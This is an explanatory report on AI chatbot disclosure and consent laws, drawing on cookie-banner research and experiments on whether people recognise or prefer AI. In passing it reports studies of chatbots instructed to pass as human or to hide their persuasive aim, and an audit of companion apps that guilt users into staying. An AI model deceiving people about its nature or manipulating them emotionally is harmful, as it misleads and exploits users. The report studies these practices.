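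It is harder to show that repetition itself changes people's answers. Farronato and colleagues randomly assigned people to see banners at most once every ten minutes or at most once an hour, and found no significant difference in their choices, although participants became more likely to disengage over time. The experiment lasted only a week, and most of its American participants were not used to seeing banners as often as Europeans do. In experiments on Europeans, participants are already used to banners. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats an earlier survey's warning that many studies are small and that their participants have already learned to click "accept".

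### Is manipulation to blame?

Defenders of the opt-in rule reply that Europe has hardly tried it. In Utz and colleagues' sample of 1,000 banners from August 2018, 95.8 percent initially offered either no choice or only a button to confirm. A year later, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites against three minimum conditions: an explicit act of consent, refusal in as few clicks as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8 percent met all three. Almost a third treated actions such as scrolling or just visiting the page as consent, which the law does not allow.

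Compliance problems have persisted. *Senseful Consense* cites a study of 500 leading German websites in which 86 percent of the banners with a "reject" option used visual cues to encourage acceptance. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) found old manipulative designs still in use years after the GDPR took effect and identified nine new ones. Regulators could start with the handful of companies that supply a large share of the banners.

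This explains why so many recorded consents are worthless, but fair banners would not necessarily produce careful decisions. When Farronato and colleagues showed people the baseline banner, 65 percent accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61 percent did so in ordinary browsing. Utz and colleagues also found more acceptances than refusals when the two buttons looked the same. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), an online experiment first published in 2021, most participants agreed whether or not the design pushed them to. The GDPR expects consent to be specific, but participants in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 1.3 percent of their answers.

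A quick answer can still reflect a real preference. Participants in Farronato and colleagues' study generally understood what cookies do. They accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government sites than on shopping sites, and more often on sites they regularly visited, which suggests they weren't clicking entirely by reflex. But 52.2 percent thought that closing a banner rejected cookies, whereas most American sites treat it as acceptance.

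Fair design therefore makes refusing easier and acceptance more believable, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Farronato and colleagues estimated that if every site had a banner, the time spent dealing with them would cost the average user about $4 a week. They calculated that letting people choose once in their browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best site-by-site banner. In a later summary, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimated that browser-level controls would bring 150 percent more benefit than banning manipulative designs, a smaller advantage but still a large one.

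In their model, the site-by-site banner that benefited users most overall showed every option clearly and treated closing the banner as acceptance. This result counts against the opt-in rule, but it arises largely because most participants wanted to accept. That is a poor reason to presume consent from the rest, especially when half of all participants believed that closing the banner meant refusing.

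### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to reduce the number of consent requests. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, would have required websites to obey an automatic signal from the visitor's browser. People could have set their preference once instead of answering every site. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that civil society groups welcomed only this part of the package.

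The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the idea when it agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Germany and France had opposed it, warning of harm to the European economy, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying against it. The Council would keep the existing opt-in rule but exempt more cookies from it. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, gives the full list:

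- transmitting a communication over a network;
- providing a service the user asked for;
- counting a site's own visitors;
- measuring media audiences;
- keeping the service or device secure;
- measuring advertisements matched to the page and not to the visitor.

Under the EU Council's position, a site would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Germany, which thought three months was enough, voted against the position, as did Austria and Estonia.

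None of this was law in early December 2026. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and 19 digital rights groups are campaigning to restore the Commission's plan (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*). The ePrivacy Directive and *Planet49* still govern cookie banners.

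### What this predicts for AI chats

If companies had to ask for consent before every AI chat, most people would probably say yes within a few seconds. The prompt would have to block the chat until they answered, so they could not ignore it as they ignore many cookie banners. Nouwens and colleagues found that people ignored a banner 3.6 times as often as a pop-up that blocked the page, but those who answered accepted at the same rate with either design.

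People would probably accept AI chats more often than cookies. Someone who refuses cookies can usually still read the page, while someone who refuses an AI chat gets no help unless the company offers a human alternative. A high acceptance rate would then be weak evidence that people wanted to talk to an AI. If the company did offer a person, it would have a financial reason to put that option behind a menu. The cookie experiments suggest that the menu would change more answers than coloring the buttons differently, so an equal-prominence rule like the one in a 2026 Senate bill on chatbots would have to cover the number of clicks each option takes.

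An AI prompt would have one clear advantage over a cookie banner because its main message, "You are about to talk to an AI system," is quick to read. But people could still stop noticing it if they saw it repeatedly. Someone who starts ten chats a day would see the prompt 3,650 times a year. If each response took 7.34 seconds, the time Farronato and colleagues' participants spent on a baseline banner, that person would spend more than seven hours a year answering prompts.

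One remedy is to let people answer once, as the Commission proposed for cookies, but with AI a stored answer could defeat part of the purpose. A person who agreed in January to talk to AI systems might not realize in June that the voice on the telephone is one. The company could store the person's consent but would still need to disclose the AI each time. The EU's own AI disclosure rule requires disclosure without requiring consent. The company should also have to record a refusal, or it could keep asking until the person gave in.

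## Laws that require companies to say a chatbot is AI

Most AI disclosure laws require only notice, so a user can continue the conversation without expressly agreeing to talk to an AI.

The main laws on commercial chatbots differ in who has the duty and what sets it off:

| Law | Who must disclose | Trigger | When | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | Intent to deceive someone in order to sell something or influence a vote | No set time | Injunctions and civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law | In force since July 2019 |
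| Utah, sellers | Sellers using generative AI | A consumer's clear question | When asked | $2,500 per violation | In force, with automatic repeal set for July 2027 |
| Utah, licensed occupations | The licensed professional | High-risk use of generative AI | At the start | $2,500 per violation | Same |
| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot to trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer might think it is human | No set time | Remedies under the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act | In force since September 2025 |
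| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system's provider | Direct interaction with people, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| South Korea, Article 31(1) | Companies offering generative or high-impact AI | Offering the product, unless the AI is apparent | In advance | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 22, 2026, with fines mostly deferred |

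### When US states require the notice

California passed the oldest of these laws in 2018. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate with a person online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the bot's user also means to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the bot is a bot.

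Suppose an online shoe shop runs a chatbot called Emma, with a photograph of a woman, and everything Emma tells customers about the shoes is true. Customers may well think Emma is an employee, but the shop has probably not broken California's law, because it has not deceived them about the shoes. *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that even if a company has lied, its intent may be hard to prove. California's chatbot law sets no penalty of its own, but prosecutors can use the state's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. That law lets courts issue injunctions, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) noted when it considered the chatbot bill.

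Maine's law has no intent requirement. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. The shoe shop would need to add that notice. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. The bill came from Amy Kuhn, a Democratic state representative, and Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* reports that it passed its committee unanimously.

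A model law from the consumer group Public Citizen has similar wording but would go further. A company would break it if it failed to give a clear notice, or if the consumer had some other reasonable basis for thinking the chatbot was human. So the shop could not rely on a line of text beneath Emma's photograph if the rest of the page still suggested that the customer was talking to a person.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires sellers to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or AI. This mainly helps people who already suspect they are talking to AI, because a customer who is convinced that the chatbot is human has no reason to ask.

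Utah has a stricter rule for people in licensed occupations, who must prominently disclose high-risk uses of generative AI even if no one asks. High-risk uses include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalized financial, legal, medical or mental health advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. They must give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one.

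Utah also has a safe harbor, under which the state cannot bring an enforcement action over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. This gives companies a good reason to disclose before anyone asks. Utah's legislature originally set its AI law to expire in May 2025 but postponed the repeal to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

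New Jersey's law covers less of the market but requires notice sooner. According to DLA Piper, it requires clear disclosure at the start whenever a bot is involved in selling or advertising merchandise or real estate. The general federal ban on deceptive practices also applies in every state. It can require disclosure if consumers would not expect a chatbot and its presence is likely to affect what they buy or do.

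### Europe's exception for obvious AI

The EU requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. This requirement does not apply where, given the circumstances, the use of AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

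A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. If a bank uses a chatbot that a software firm supplies under its own name, Article 50(1) puts the duty on the software firm. ESIGN instead puts its duty on the company that deals with the consumer, which is also the one that could supply a human alternative.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception as applying only where there is "almost no doubt left" about what people are dealing with, since people may know that chatbots exist without recognizing one. Examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. Helpdesk chatbots don't qualify if people might take the answers for a human's. Providers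 also can't rely on the exception if a system's users include children, older people or others for whom the AI is less obvious.

Under the guidelines, a company does not meet the disclosure requirement if it only mentions the AI in its terms and conditions, calls the chatbot an "assistant", or posts a general statement that its website's services use AI. AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making bookings, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

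The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed several parts of the AI Act but not the duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both confirm that this duty kept its original date of August 2. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Omnibus on AI is separate from the cookie package, which is still under negotiation.

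### Advance notice in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that companies need not give this notice if the use of AI is apparent, for example from the product's name, or if they use the AI only internally.

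Korea lets companies put the notice in their terms of service, so its "in advance" rule isn't necessarily stricter than the EU's "at the latest at the time of the first interaction". A user could accept the terms in January and start a chat in June without remembering any mention of AI. A separate duty to label AI output partly addresses this problem. According to Shin & Kim, the government's guidelines call for chat services to give an initial notice or keep a logo on display. Voice assistants need to give notice before use but don't have to repeat it at each request.

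A company risks a fine for failing to give advance notice and an order to correct the problem for failing to label its output. Neither is likely soon. The US International Trade Administration reports that the Korean ministry in charge is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

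A notice at the start of a conversation may not be enough for someone who spends hours talking to a companion chatbot. Several states therefore require companies to repeat it.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone who talked to an AI companion from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. would see the notice at 6, 9 and midnight. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

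California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Companies must repeat the notice every three hours only for users they know are minors, and that reminder must also suggest taking a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. California has since enacted more rules for companion chatbots available to children, including default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

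By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose clearly that the chatbot is AI, but differ on whether companies must repeat the disclosure. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Washington has the broadest rule against chatbots claiming to be human. Companies there must prevent such claims to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

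These laws would rarely help a bank's customers. Tobey and colleagues note that every law but Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. Lawmakers were mostly worried about emotional dependence, suicide and harm to children, so they also required crisis protocols and, in ten states, extra protections for minors.

The reminders raise a problem for a consent rule based on ESIGN. If people can forget within three hours that they are talking to an AI, the consent they gave at the start may not mean much by the end. Reading a repeated notice takes a few seconds, but asking for consent again every three hours could lead to the same hasty clicks as cookie banners.

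### Why lawmakers stopped at notice

Most of the reasons lawmakers give for these laws concern deception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says the rules will help people recognize AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. A recital to the AI Act adds that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions about its output and avoid relying on it too much. In Maine, supporters also presented their bill as a transparency measure.

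Requiring only notice is reasonable if deception is the whole problem, because a company that clearly says its chatbot is an AI is no longer misleading anyone about that. But people who don't want to talk to an AI can leave only if they have somewhere else to go. A customer whose bank handles complaints only through a chatbot can do little with the notice. Congress had a similar concern about customers without computers when it passed the ESIGN Act in 2000.

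Another reason is inconvenience. The European Commission wants disclosures to be proportionate, so that they don't disrupt the service or cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. It thinks a single prominent notice will be enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. Europe's experience with cookie banners makes the Commission's concern easy to understand, but it is a stronger argument against asking for consent at every chat than against asking once, or only when the stakes are high.

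These two reasons explain why lawmakers chose disclosure, but neither shows that they considered requiring consent and rejected it. The European guidelines, for example, never discuss an opt-in rule as an alternative.

### The First Amendment

In the United States, a law requiring even a one-sentence notice raises a constitutional question, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech.

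The most helpful precedent for AI disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose certain costs in their advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are chatting with an AI system" fits that description well when the chatbot is selling a product, such as shoes.

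Opponents can cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against two notices that California had required in pregnancy centers. One told patients about state-funded services including abortion, a topic the court considered clearly controversial. The court also faulted the state for justifying the other notice with a hypothetical harm. A plain AI disclosure is much less contentious than the abortion notice. A reminder to take a break is more vulnerable to challenge, since it is closer to advice than to a fact about the service. A companion chatbot's conversation may also not count as commercial speech, in which case courts might not apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test.

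Disclosure laws that cover bots that don't sell anything could threaten people's anonymity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early, broader version of California's bot bill partly because people accused of being bots might have to reveal who they are to prove they were human. The final law's limits on purpose and intent reduce that risk but also make the law hard to enforce.

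An opt-in rule would restrict companies more than a notice requirement would, because their AI could not speak until the person agreed. California's rule on automatic calling devices offers some precedent. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a live caller must first ask whether the person consents to hear a recorded message, and must also say if the recording uses an artificial voice. A federal appeals court upheld California's restrictions on such calls against a First Amendment challenge in *Bland v. Fessler* (1996), before the artificial-voice requirement existed.

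That decision would help a state defend a consent rule for unexpected AI calls more than it would help defend one for chatbots. A recorded call interrupts people at home, whereas someone who opens a chat window has usually chosen to start a conversation. To defend a chatbot rule, the state would have to argue that the person chose to talk to the company and not to its AI.

### Conflicting rules and federal pressure

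Companies also complain that the rules differ from state to state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states and warns of an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". For simple disclosure, though, the shoe shop could probably satisfy California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah with one plain notice that appeared at the start of every chat and stayed on the screen.

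The differences matter more for companion chatbots, where states disagree about age checks, crisis procedures and which products the law covers. If only one state had a consent rule, the shop would have to work out where each customer was or ask every customer in the country for consent.

President Trump used the patchwork of state laws to justify an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that compelled disclosures in ways that might violate the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission was directed to consider a national AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

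An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can do that. The order called for Congress to override state AI laws but exempt child safety laws. That exemption would protect at least part of most companion chatbot laws, but not a general disclosure or consent rule for adults.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first major test of such disclosure laws. It would have required companies to tell consumers about any AI system intended to interact with them, even when no important decision was at stake, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The legislature had already postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, when Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on several constitutional grounds on April 9. On April 24, the Justice Department filed its own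 complaint, objecting to the act's disclosure requirements among other things.

Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to the trade website Compliance Hub. On May 14, while xAI's challenge was still pending, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as covering automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the litigation delays it.

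The temporary order did not settle whether Colorado could require AI disclosure, and the general duty was removed before it took effect. The episode suggests that a disclosure rule is safer on its own than inside a larger, more controversial law. Colorado still has a narrower rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* describes a separate 2026 act that requires operators of conversational AI services to tell users that they are interacting with AI. From January 1, 2027, operators will also have to give minors persistent or repeated disclosures, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

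Enforcement elsewhere offers few lessons so far. DLA Piper's January 2026 survey mentions no penalty under any of the state disclosure laws. Article 50(1) has applied for only four months, and Korea has barely begun to enforce its rule. Companies' compliance so far may owe more to reputation and general consumer protection law than to the new statutes.

### Laws that go beyond notice

None of the general consumer laws in DLA Piper's survey requires a person to agree before an AI system starts or continues a conversation, and neither does the EU's Article 50(1) or Korea's Article 31(1). The common requirements that Tobey and colleagues identified in the twelve companion chatbot laws also do not include consent to the interaction, although many of those laws give parents some control over a child's use.

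This is good evidence that an ESIGN-style rule would be new for ordinary consumer dealings, but it doesn't prove that no such rule exists. DLA Piper looked for disclosure laws, and did so before most of the 2026 legislative sessions had finished. A consent requirement could also be in a statute on another subject. California's rule on recorded calls, for example, is in its Public Utilities Code and appears in neither survey. Some health laws go further and require a patient's consent before a therapist uses AI in certain ways.

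## What people do when told about AI or given a choice

Lawmakers who require AI disclosure assume that people can't always recognize an AI system without being told, and that some would act differently if they knew. Those who require an opt-in also assume that people have a preference worth asking about. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but often by measuring sales, which are hard to interpret.

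### Recognizing an AI without being told

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a Turing test with 284 participants, some of them psychology students and the rest recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In each game, a participant texted another participant and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which one was human. Random guessing would pick the AI half the time.

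Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, instead of the real person, in 73 percent of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent, about as often as they would have by guessing, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent.

The two higher figures came from models that Jones and Bergen had told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they told the models only to convince people that they were human, the figures fell to 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for LLaMa. A company therefore has considerable control over whether customers recognize that its chatbot is an AI. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate how convincing a chatbot can now be.

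Neither age nor knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who would guess correctly. Participants asked a partner directly whether it was human in only 19 percent of games, even though their task was to find the human. They had little reason to trust the answer, but the low rate still raises doubts about laws like Utah's rule for sellers, which requires disclosure only when a customer asks.

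AI voices were easier to recognize, at least in 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed these recordings with conversations between humans. In an online game, 397 players made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. Depending on the system, they took the AI for a human 7 to 31 percent of the time. They recognized real people up to 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

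The AI systems were recognizable mainly by how they sounded. What they said made sense, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely paused, said "um" or took an audible breath. Players who knew AI well were right 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for those who knew it least. The second group misjudged more than a third of the recordings even though they were listening for the difference. Someone who answers an unexpected call isn't listening for it, and companies can add the missing sounds.

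People recognize a chatbot much more easily when it writes like one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with one about a public policy. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. In that group, 29.5 percent wrongly remembered seeing one.

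A single written message gives readers fewer clues about whether an AI wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which some participants saw an AI-written message but were not told who wrote it. Of these, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

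### What disclosure does to sales and service

The best-known experiment on disclosure is now mostly of historical interest. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent, to about a fifth of the rate without disclosure.

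Hang-ups did not explain the result. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the chatbot disclosed later in the conversation and when customers had used AI before. More customers have used AI now, which is a good reason to expect a smaller drop today. The 2019 calls were also highly structured, while current systems can answer unscripted questions.

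A later experiment found a much smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with a Chinese freight platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. The paper's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the calls probably took place before the release of ChatGPT. The two experiments also measured different choices, since a driver who ignores the platform may miss paid work, while a customer who turns down a sales call loses only an unsolicited offer.

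Xu and colleagues also added interjections and filler words, which Li and colleagues' systems lacked, to some versions of the chatbot. With these additions, the response rate rose by more than 5.6 percent, the share of drivers who said they would accept an order rose by 10.1 percent, and conversations lasted 24.9 percent longer. Results improved even when the chatbot disclosed that it was artificial. A company could therefore comply with a disclosure law and still recover some of the lost responses by making the voice sound more human.

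Hiding the AI can also make customers less satisfied. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, participants who were not told what they were dealing with gave the lowest satisfaction ratings of any group. They reported fewer negative emotions than the other groups but expressed more of them. This may be because people exaggerate their displeasure when they think a human might respond to it.

*CompanionSim* (2026) reports that Americans liked a chatbot less, and were less confident in its competence, when it made statements about being an AI. People who often used AI gave higher ratings overall, so the average response to disclosure may change as more people use AI regularly.

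### Labels barely affect persuasion

Disclosure has had much less effect in experiments on political persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One group saw no label, and a second saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim.

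| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as practically zero, and the label's effect was well within that range. This is stronger evidence that the label made no practical difference than simply failing to find an effect. Participants had also noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of those who saw it without the instructions remembered it.

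Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, which may be why the label failed. But Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels had no significant effect, even though many of their participants did not already know AI was involved. They showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies and attributed it to an AI expert, a human expert, or no one. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label and by about one point compared with the human label. Older participants, however, responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

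These results are consistent with the sales experiments. A reader can judge an argument about drug imports on its merits, but someone buying a financial product has to rely on the seller's knowledge and good faith. People might reasonably ignore an AI label on an argument but act on one during a sale.

The results also bear on what a consent prompt should include. ESIGN makes a bank explain the consequences of agreeing to electronic records, as well as the fact that they are electronic. Someone opening a chat window may already know what "You are about to talk to an AI system" tells them, but probably not what "This AI has instructions to persuade you to renew" does. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could move on, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have refused to start. The third group also learned several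 things at once, including that the chatbot was supposed to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious.

### Reminders and lonely users

Several states require companion chatbots to keep reminding users that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders might not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument.

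Laestadius and Campos-Castillo start from studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know the chatbot isn't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to create closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment that lawmakers want to weaken. It could also hurt people who have little other support, by telling them that the one companion they rely on isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

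The first step of this argument is well supported, and it casts doubt on the idea that attached users have forgotten their companions aren't human. The claims about harm are more speculative. Users do report sadness that their companions aren't human, but this doesn't show that a periodic notice makes them sadder. The evidence offered for the most serious risk is the final message of one young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. That is a reason for caution, but it can't show how common the danger is or whether reminders increase it.

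*CompanionSim* offers some indirect evidence for reminders. It suggests that statements about being an AI make people like and trust a chatbot less, so they might also weaken an unhealthy attachment. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their label had practically no effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot, and neither experiment followed people who had spent months with a companion.

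*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which 183 people were randomly assigned to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Reminders might help or harm lonely people most, but the trial didn't compare people who received them with people who didn't.

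The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as trying to make them feel guilty for leaving, and these tactics kept people engaged for longer. Telling users that the companion is an AI does not prevent this. If attachment is the concern, banning manipulative goodbyes looks like a better first step than repeating a fact users already know.

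Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is less risky during a casual conversation than when someone is seeking comfort. They want researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. They also want studies of the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026). An experiment could randomly assign users to no reminders, reminders every three hours, or reminders delayed until an emotional conversation is over, and then compare the groups' distress and dependence.

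### Choosing between an AI and a person

The largest test of what people choose comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI, and explained that a human would make the hiring decision.

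Among applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. The share was 81.6 percent among people who applied remotely and 69.3 percent among those who walked into a recruitment office.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Applicants could talk to the AI whenever they liked, even right after receiving the invitation, but had to wait for a recruiter. Attitudes toward AI seem to have mattered less. In a follow-up survey, 77 percent of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, but so had 65 percent of those who expected a negative effect. Only 14 percent of invited applicants completed the survey.

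The way the company asked may also have favored the AI. Applicants could choose an interviewer when they received the invitation, but if they didn't answer in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Unlike under an opt-out rule, silence did not commit anyone to an AI interview. But these applicants were already talking to the AI when they had to decide, and some may have found it easier to continue.

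In the same experiment, about 22 percent of the applicants who had a choice picked a human. Among those assigned to the AI without a choice, only 5 percent ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. Most people who would have preferred a human apparently went along with the AI, much as many of AARP's respondents put up with paper statements they had never chosen. Job applicants have a reason not to complain, and others may have dropped out without explaining why. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for an opt-in rule, because it suggests that a notice-only rule would leave many preferences hidden.

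Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73 percent of the time, compared with 8.70 percent for those assigned to a human. The two groups were about equally likely to recommend the company, although those assigned to the AI found the conversation less natural. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired through the AI were no less productive.

However, the setting was unusually favorable to AI because most applicants were in their twenties and a human still decided whom to hire. The company had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study.

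A choice can also hurt the person who makes it. Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills), so an employer could treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this problem by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment. In the model, applicants as a group benefit from having a choice when employers ignore which option they pick. But when employers use the choice in their decisions, weaker applicants are worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random, even if everyone understands what the choice implies about ability.

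A similar problem could arise outside hiring. An insurer might notice that customers who insist on talking to a person tend to have more complicated claims, and start treating the request as a warning sign. A consent rule for AI would therefore need to limit how companies can use people's answers.

Comparable evidence from customer service is scarce. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues let the people they called choose between the chatbot and a human. The hiring result may not apply to customer service, because someone disputing a bill may want a person with the authority to cancel it, while the job applicants only had to answer questions.

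### Informed choice or prejudice?

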